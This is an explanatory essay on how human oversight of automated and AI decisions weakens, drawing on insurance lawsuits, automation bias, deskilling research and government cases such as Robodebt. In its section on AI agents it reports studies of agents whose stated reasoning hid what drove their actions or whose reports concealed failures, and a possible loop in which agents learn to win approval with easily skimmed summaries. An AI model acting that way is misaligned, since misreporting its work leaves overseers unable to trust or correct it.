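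By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

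### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, and its subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. According to the complaint, as Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes it, nH Predict compares the patient with a database of six million others and produces an ideal length of stay and a target discharge date.

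In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these predictions to stop paying for nursing care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. After the insurer stopped paying, he spent about $150,000 on care until his death a year later. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions, and that the suit had no merit (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

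The lawsuit became known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 denials that nobody appealed might be right or wrong, so nobody can calculate the tool's error rate from the appeals alone.

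The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but it doesn't show whether the tool caused the rise or whether UnitedHealth changed its policies at the same time.

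The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

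UnitedHealth still denies the allegations, most recently in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change because the court asked both sides in September to propose extensions.

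### Why reviewers with enough time still defer

A reviewer with twenty minutes per case may still approve every answer the system gives, sometimes for a sensible reason. Suppose the system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, an experienced reviewer working alone is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 140 times. The system will be right in 95 of those disagreements and the reviewer in 45. If she knows nothing else about a case, she will be right most often by always accepting the system's answer. But then she corrects none of the 45 errors she would have avoided by herself.

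She helps only if she can tell those 45 cases from the other 95, which usually requires evidence that the system lacked or misread, such as a payslip showing three months of arrears. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies that is consistent with this. In that survey, combining people and AI made performance worse where the AI outperformed people, but improved it elsewhere.

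Automation bias goes further than sensible trust, because the reviewer disregards evidence of a mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on this and on a related tendency called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An officer who opens a file already marked "refuse" may start by looking for reasons to refuse, and a large payment into the claimant's account looks like one. If she had read the file before seeing the AI's decision, she might have asked why the payment was so large.

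Routine makes both problems worse. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychological distinction between fast, habitual judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people do not easily switch to the slow kind mid-task. A reviewer whose system is right 19 times out of 20 spends most of her day confirming correct answers, so she gets little practice at noticing errors.

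It is hard to tell from a low detection rate alone which of these causes is at work. Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands because they trusted the agent, or because they failed to read or understand the commands. More time would help with careless reading but less with misplaced trust.

Oversight can also be dull and discouraging without great time pressure. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months through twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. The tutors checked an AI learning assistant available to 159 statistics students, and each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way, but they disliked the repetition and could not see whether their corrections made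 a difference.

Faas and colleagues then changed the software in six ways. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to check made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, with some reason, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first and the assistant was updated with it only once. The study is small, and it covers the tutors' experience but doesn't show how many of the assistant's mistakes they missed.

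Employers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with the system. According to a report by the health news site STAT on internal UnitedHealth documents, cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected. For a single projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target were averaged over many patients, staff would have more room for exceptions, but they would need to balance each long stay with a short one. In their complaint, the families allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care.

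No court has ruled on that allegation, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records from November 2017 onward on how the staff who make these recommendations were evaluated, paid and disciplined. If the allegation is true, those staff were in much the same position as the benefits officer whose agency marked her down for every override. Cigna may have put milder pressure of the same kind on its doctors, since its monthly scorecards measured how quickly they cleared cases.

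### What AI agents add

A claims officer usually judges one finished proposal, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps and may ask for permission at several of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make oversight harder and weaken the abilities it requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

Users who must keep approving an agent's actions can develop approval fatigue, in which they stop looking closely at what they approve. The time saved makes this tempting. If an agent asks for permission 120 times a day, a user who considers each request for 30 seconds spends an hour on them, but could finish in four minutes by giving each one two seconds.

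A request can also be hard to judge in isolation. Letting an agent delete a folder may be safe if it made a backup ten steps earlier, and disastrous if it didn't. The user has to remember the plan and what the agent has already done, as well as read the request.

Agents also leave very long records, which may include their written reasoning, the tools they chose, the instructions they sent to those tools, and their messages to other agents. If an agent produced 50,000 words in a day, its user would need more than three hours to read them at 250 words a minute. Even reading everything might not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions, or its report concealed a failure. A longer record can therefore leave the user without the epistemic access that oversight requires.

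The user is often also the overseer. Checking is a benefits officer's job, but a programmer who gives a task to a coding agent mainly wants the program finished, and every careful check delays it. The recruiter who must also correct unfairness faces a similar conflict.

The direct evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the argument for it. The best evidence comes from research with experienced developers who oversee coding agents, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' complaints that approving an agent's work is stultifying. They add early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from overseeing an agent.

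Many Claude Code users have granted the agent sweeping permissions. They may have grown tired of approving requests, or they may have watched the agent work well for months and reasonably decided to trust it.

The most worrying part of the argument is also the most speculative. Tired users approve quickly, and developers may count those approvals as successes. If developers then train agents to win approval, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken review further. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but present no measurements of the whole process. Each step seems plausible, but a developer could break the loop by checking approvals against independent measures of quality.

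One objection is that people will learn to oversee agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it does not show that people cannot get better at it.

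Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and better logs would help, but these would not solve the whole problem. Users also need time to read an explanation, and a persuasive but wrong one can anchor them just as a proposed decision can. Better logs don't shorten long hours or stop a manager from rewarding speed. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that extended use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it.

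### When review changes outcomes

Appeals show that people can reach a different result when they review a case again. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, so appeals overturned about 17% of all denials.

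UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth processed half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that were appealed. These figures concern admission to a facility, and the inspector general did not assess nH Predict, so they cannot show whether the lawsuit's claims are true.

In an appeal, unlike a routine approval, somebody with a reason to think the decision wrong has picked out the case and may have supplied more evidence, and the reviewer has to answer a specific objection. These differences also limit what we can conclude from the 95% reversal rate. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so reviewers might have reversed a much smaller share of the 82% of denials that nobody appealed. Some reversals may rest on documents the first reviewer didn't have. HHS OIG still concluded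 from the high rate that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care.

A second doctor's review does not always correct a mistaken refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients whose claims Cigna refused through PxDx. Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. ProPublica asked how he could have documented one without a test. He then took the case to an outside doctor, who reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

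Both of the later reviewers apparently considered his records, so something besides opening the file must have mattered. The outside doctor was independent of the insurer and asked a better question, which was whether the test made sense for this patient. One case is not enough to tell whether the independence or the question made the difference. The outside review came seven months after the test, and few patients would have the knowledge or patience to pursue $350 that far.

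Medicare itself now uses AI to help review some requests. A pilot called WISeR began in six states in January 2026, and the agency that runs Medicare says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot has produced inappropriately high denial rates. The group sued in March for records about the pilot's safeguards and performance. The agency's assurance would be more convincing if the agency also published how many cases each clinician decides in a day and how often clinicians reject the system's recommendations.

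## How skills, staff and fallback procedures disappear

Most of the doctors who signed Cigna's denials could presumably have judged a claim if they had been given five minutes and the patient's file. But extra time only helps people who still know how to do the work. In the first month of its pilot, the invented home insurer could have gone back to its old process in an afternoon by telling its 30 experienced handlers to ignore the tool's drafts. Two years later it can't, although nobody has forbidden it. Most of the team has left, the remaining handlers are out of practice, and newcomers have had no easy claims to learn on. The insurer has also let its old manuals and software lapse.

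### Bainbridge's ironies

Individual skill usually fades first, and unlike approval fatigue, this loss does not go away with rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how industrial plant operators lose their skills. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates everything possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for such tasks.

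Experienced operators who spend long enough only watching a plant may come to control it like novices. They once needed only a few small adjustments to move it smoothly to a new level, but now they may overshoot and make the output swing around the target. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

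Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to monitor an automated system are often those who used to do the work by hand, so they have skills that later operators will lack. A trial in the system's first year may therefore overestimate how well people will supervise it in its tenth. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

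Later aviation research partly qualifies her account. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Benefits officers and claims handlers need the same three abilities.

### What happened to the colonoscopists

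The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A standard measure of the doctors' work is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

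In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. In unassisted examinations, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the tool was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

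The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though one would expect it to fall if the doctors had become worse at their job.

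Detection with the tool's help is also puzzling, because at 25.3% in the second period it was lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that the tool only partly made up for it. The patients or the workload may instead have changed in ways that the adjustments missed.

Even if the tool was responsible, three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the tool was off. In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need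 when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after adjustment. However, the experienced doctors had not found more polyps with the tool, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the final phase.

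The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so performance without AI may decline during use and recover afterwards. If so, the decline is a bigger problem for an organisation whose system fails suddenly than for one that gives up its system for good, because staff facing a sudden failure would be in the position of the Polish doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, concludes that such single studies, or studies with limited designs, do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

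Evidence from other work supports the same conclusion but is no stronger. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* mentions accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, many had forgotten how to do certain routine tasks.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help can worsen people's unaided performance within 15 minutes. The researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants got 57% of the next three problems right, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant. In a larger repeat with better-matched groups, the figures were 71% and 77%. The drop was mostly among people who had mainly asked for answers, while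 those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. An experiment this short probably measures effort more than lost ability, and participants had little reason to try hard because their pay did not depend on their answers.

### Where new experts come from

The insurer's remaining handlers were once good at the job, but new handlers have few easy claims left to learn on because the system now settles or refuses everything below £5,000. New handlers used to start with broken windows and small leaks, and moved on to subsidence and suspected fraud after a year or two.

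Newcomers who work with AI from the start may also learn less. Anthropic tested this with 52 software developers who had to learn something new to complete a coding task. It randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about why code fails, which is what someone checking an AI system's code most needs to know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the assistant did not save a significant amount of time, and that the developers who delegated the work to it scored lowest.

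The design of an AI tool seems to greatly affect whether its users build or lose skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam than those who practised without AI, but students whose AI tutor was designed to make them work through the problems did no worse. Tsipursky also cites a study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI.

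However, good tools can't help juniors learn on the job if firms don't hire them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% by September 2025 from its peak in late 2022. It argues that organisations that stop hiring junior developers will have no senior ones in five to ten years. The 20% fall doesn't mean that hiring has stopped, and its start around the launch of ChatGPT doesn't prove that AI caused it. But the delay matters, because a firm that stopped training juniors today might not notice a shortage until the early 2030s and would then need several more years to correct it.

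### Too few people to keep in the loop

At the insurer, staff left after automation, but staff cuts can also come first. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after government cutbacks. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

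Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT, not about decisions on farm payments or food aid. He wanted the agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only if the agency had a sound risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a protected buffer zone between them. He also wanted continuous monitoring and more regulation of AI. Another official at the conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, instead favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, since whoever hands it over remains responsible for the consequences.

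The official's remarks illustrate how budget cuts can determine whether people keep control of AI, though they are not his department's policy and his conditions were more careful than the headline suggests. Whoever cut the department's staff and contracts may not have been thinking about AI. Yet if an approval step needs staff the agency no longer has, the agency must restore the posts, stop using the AI agents or drop the step, and dropping the step is the cheapest option.

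### Records, contracts and tools

Even if the insurer could rehire all 20 of its former handlers tomorrow, they couldn't simply resume work. Nobody has updated the claims manual since the pilot, and the licence for the old software has expired. Recent files contain the system's results but not the notes a handler would have made about a doubtful roof or an inconsistent date. The full history of decisions is on the vendor's servers, in a format that only the vendor's product reads easily. Each of these changes saved a little money, and none looked like a decision to give up human control.

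The insurer can no longer do its own work without its vendor's product. The vendor can raise the price, withdraw the product or change how it behaves, as Anthropic did when it changed the default in Claude Code. The product can also suffer an outage. Planet Earth and Beyond's *AI Deskilling* cites anecdotal reports that developers found their tasks considerably harder when Anthropic's Claude was unavailable.

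Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress told the conference where Rojas spoke that AI was "more like a utility than a capital investment". According to Will, she wanted vendors to be flexible because the tools change so quickly. An agency that can switch vendors is better protected against price rises and outages. But switching doesn't make the agency's staff any better able to do the work themselves.

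### What it would cost to go back

A rough calculation with invented figures shows why the insurer is unlikely to reverse its decision. A handler costs £45,000 a year and the system £200,000. New handlers need six months before they can decide claims alone. If the system stopped suddenly, the insurer would also have to pay contractors to decide the 400 claims a day that its ten handlers can't manage, which comes to 50,000 claims over the 125 working days in those six months.

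| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly saving: 20 handlers, less the cost of the system | £700,000 |
| Recruiting and training 20 new handlers, at £20,000 each | £400,000 |
| Six months' pay while they learn | £450,000 |
| Contractors for 50,000 claims, at £25 each | £1,250,000 |
| Total cost of rebuilding after a sudden stop | £2,100,000 |

If the insurer planned its return to human handlers and kept the system running while they learned, it would need no contractors and would spend £850,000, or about 15 months' saving. Rebuilding the team after a sudden stop would cost three years' saving. The vendor can exploit this by raising its price. At £800,000 a year, four times the current price, the system would still cost the insurer £100,000 a year less than 20 handlers, before counting the cost of rebuilding the team.

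On these figures, the finance director's cuts pay for themselves as long as the chance of a sudden stop is below about one in three each year, and it is probably much lower. But the calculation leaves out the customers who would wait months for money to repair a burst pipe. It also assumes that contractors are available. If rival insurers had dismissed their own handlers and relied on the same vendor, they would all be looking for the same few contractors in the same week.

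The saving appears in every annual budget, but the cost of rebuilding appears only when the insurer has to pay it. Few companies seem to plan for it. The News' *Is AI deskilling you?* reports a survey of just over 70 senior executives by the consultancy BCG, in which half said that critical skills were eroding in their organisations. Only one company in ten had a plan for this, and one in three had never discussed it. The survey recorded executives' impressions and did not measure skills.

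### Skills that nobody misses

One might reply that societies lose skills all the time and are usually better off. Few people today can grind grain, navigate by the stars or calculate with logarithm tables. Dutch officials no longer estimate a shopkeeper's income to work out his daughter's student grant, and few students would want them to resume. Fears about earlier tools have often proved wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because it takes over reasoning as well as storage and calculation, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

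In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) accepts that tasks become obsolete but argues that the judgment people developed by doing them may still be needed. For example, a doctor doesn't need to calculate every risk score by hand but must be able to notice when one is implausible.

Losing a skill is generally much more dangerous when people need that skill to recognise the system's mistakes. Someone who has never ground grain can still tell that flour is bad, because the bread will be bad too. But when an insurer's system wrongly refuses a claim, the refusal looks just like a correct one, and usually only someone who knows how to assess claims can tell the difference.

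Not everyone has to keep the skill, because modern societies depend on specialists. A few well-practised handlers, perhaps drilled regularly without the system, might be enough to check its work, but they could not replace it at short notice. Yao adds that a community can keep a few experts and still leave most of the people affected with no usable way to get reasons or a remedy.

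## How governments automate decisions by statute, software and targets

The invented insurer came to depend on its system without anyone deciding that it should. A government can become dependent in the same way, but it can also remove people from decisions deliberately, using powers that firms lack. Parliament can pass a law under which a computer's output counts as an official's decision. An agency can require its staff to use software that limits the conclusions they can reach. Ministers can set targets for how much work agencies must hand to AI, and let the agencies choose which decisions to automate.

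### A computer's output as an official's decision

A law usually gives a power to a particular person, such as the head of a department, who then authorises officials to use it. If a computer calculates a benefit by itself, a claimant could argue that nobody entitled to make the decision has made it. Legislators can rule out this argument by declaring that the computer's output counts as the official's decision.

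Australian law has allowed computer programs to make social security decisions since 2001. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the department's secretary may arrange for programs to make any decision that the secretary or another officer could make. The law treats the result as the secretary's own decision. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, counted 64 statutes that allow automated decisions, in areas including migration, aged care and veterans' benefits.

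These provisions are useful where the answer follows from a formula. They settle who has legally made a decision, but they don't make the calculation correct.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme developed by Australia's Department of Human Services to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The benefit a person could receive depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings over a much longer period, often a whole year. When the two didn't seem to match, officials used to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips.

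Under Robodebt, the department instead asked the recipient to explain the difference, usually online. If the recipient didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the software spread the earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt. Officials no longer had to examine the case first. Information Age reports that full automation was meant to produce as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year.

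Spreading the earnings evenly, known as income averaging, could create a debt where none existed. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefits only after losing her job, and correctly reports no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides that by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

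Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. With no income, the woman was entitled to the full A$550. With an income of A$1,000, she would have received only A$125. The program would therefore calculate that she had been overpaid by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and the department would demand A$5,525 that she didn't owe. Averaging works for someone who earns the same all year, but people who claim benefits often have casual work or have just lost a job.

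The Robodebt program divided one number by another and applied a formula to the result, which is not AI. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, makes the same point. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it also found the system extremely rigid because the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them.

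An official who looked at the woman's file might have noticed that she had worked for only half the year. But an official ordered to average her income would have produced the same false debt. Having officials review each case again would have helped only if they could also reject averaging.

### The warnings about Robodebt

Section 6A let a computer make the decisions, but it did not let the department replace the income calculation in the Social Security Act with a simpler one. Government lawyers had noticed this problem before the scheme began.

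LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, sets out the Royal Commission's account. In June 2014, the Department of Human Services described the scheme's main features in an internal minute without identifying the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services then sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that Human Services received this advice at the time. In January 2015, however, Human Services advised its minister, Marise Payne, in a brief that the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to cabinet said that no change was necessary.

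More warnings came after the scheme started. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish them. A recipient who appealed could therefore get a debt cancelled while the scheme went on making the same error for everyone else. This fits Dan Davies's account of accountability sinks, because the feedback did not reach anyone who would correct the rule. The Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings and that the agency tell senior officials about important ones.

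The Robodebt scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that one recipient's debt, calculated by averaging, was unlawful, and announced that it would stop raising debts by that method alone.

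By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. It cost the government a net A$565 million after refunds and other expenses, according to the Royal Commission, as cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The government began refunding the debts in 2020. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 each if 400,000 people had shared it equally. The claimants went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. It therefore agreed to the largest compensation payment only after a public inquiry, almost six years after the scheme ended.

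The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. One was to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and independent experts could examine the business rules. Another was to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework when OAIC wrote its review.

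### What Australian agencies disclose

In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so: the tax office, the benefits agency Services Australia, and the veterans' and health departments. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. No agency had published a policy on when and how it would automate decisions.

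The other 19 agencies may not have been hiding anything, since an agency can have the authority to automate decisions and never use it. OAIC staff tested what an ordinary person could learn from a simple search, without asking any of these agencies directly. Where an agency disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence, and they judged that two more agencies were probably automating decisions.

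One agency stated that it did not use AI in decision-making without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true, because a fee calculator need not be AI. The department that ran Robodebt could have published a similar statement about AI without telling recipients about the income averaging. OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every kind of automated decision, including those made by simple calculators, and list those decisions.

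From 10 December 2026, agencies and many firms will legally have to explain in their privacy policies whether they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*. This should make it easier to find out that a computer is involved, but people are unlikely to learn from a privacy policy that the computer's formula is wrong.

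### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan automated accusations of fraud as well as debts. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the reports differed, it sent the claimant questions, and if the claimant didn't answer in time, it could find fraud without any official taking part. Fraud involves an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records does not establish. The penalty could be four times the amount overpaid.

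The agency later reviewed these cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate shows that some human involvement is not an adequate safeguard. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by affected claimants.

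*The Automated Administrative State* describes Michigan's system as part of a wider pattern that includes software US agencies have used to evaluate teachers and assess criminal defendants. In a law review article on welfare-fraud algorithms, Gilman adds that private vendors have profited by promising efficiency that their products did not deliver.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a harsh rule left the officials who handled cases little room to decide. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select applications for its staff to check, and the staff could not see why the model had selected a family. If parents could not prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay the full amount.

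The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government, which resigned the following month. In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis had recommended hardship clauses for automated systems, but the law on these benefits lacked one, so officials who recognised an absurd result did not believe they could demand a smaller repayment. A better risk model might have selected different families, but it would not have reduced what each had to repay.

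### Software that limits what an official can conclude

An official who handles every case personally can still lack room to decide if the software she must use offers no way to reach or record a particular conclusion. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the data scientist Talbert (2026) gives an example from the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits.

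Examiners who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use a program called eCAT, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool. It takes them through the five steps the regulations prescribe, with required questions at each step. It then uses their answers to generate the official explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

At the last step, examiners use the medical-vocational guidelines. The Social Security Administration introduced these three tables and one numbered rule, Rule 204.00, in 1979 to make decisions more consistent, according to its 2024 document *The Medical-Vocational Guidelines*. A rule can direct a decision, which means it determines the result once the facts are settled. It can also serve as a framework that guides the examiner's judgment about a case it does not fully cover.

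The Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2016) illustrates the second use with a claimant who has a visual impairment and feels anxious in crowds. He therefore cannot work with the public, but he can still work with colleagues and supervisors. His limitations rule out few unskilled jobs, so the examiner uses the rule as a framework and denies the claim.

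The agency configured version 9.0 of eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. It announced the change in an administrative message and did not amend the regulation. Every examiner in the country then had to work within the new setting.

This change may well have been an improvement. If examiners were using the rule incorrectly, the software prevented a mistake, just as an online form rejects 31 February. Talbert worries that an agency could block a lawful line of reasoning in the same way. The examiner would be unable to record that reasoning, so a judge reading the explanation would have no reason to ask why it was missing and would probably assume the examiner had found it unconvincing.

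Talbert considers immigration enforcement a stronger case. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to detain people, and it removed the tool's option to recommend release. One study estimated that this cut releases by half. A written order to detain more people would probably have attracted more attention than this change to the software.

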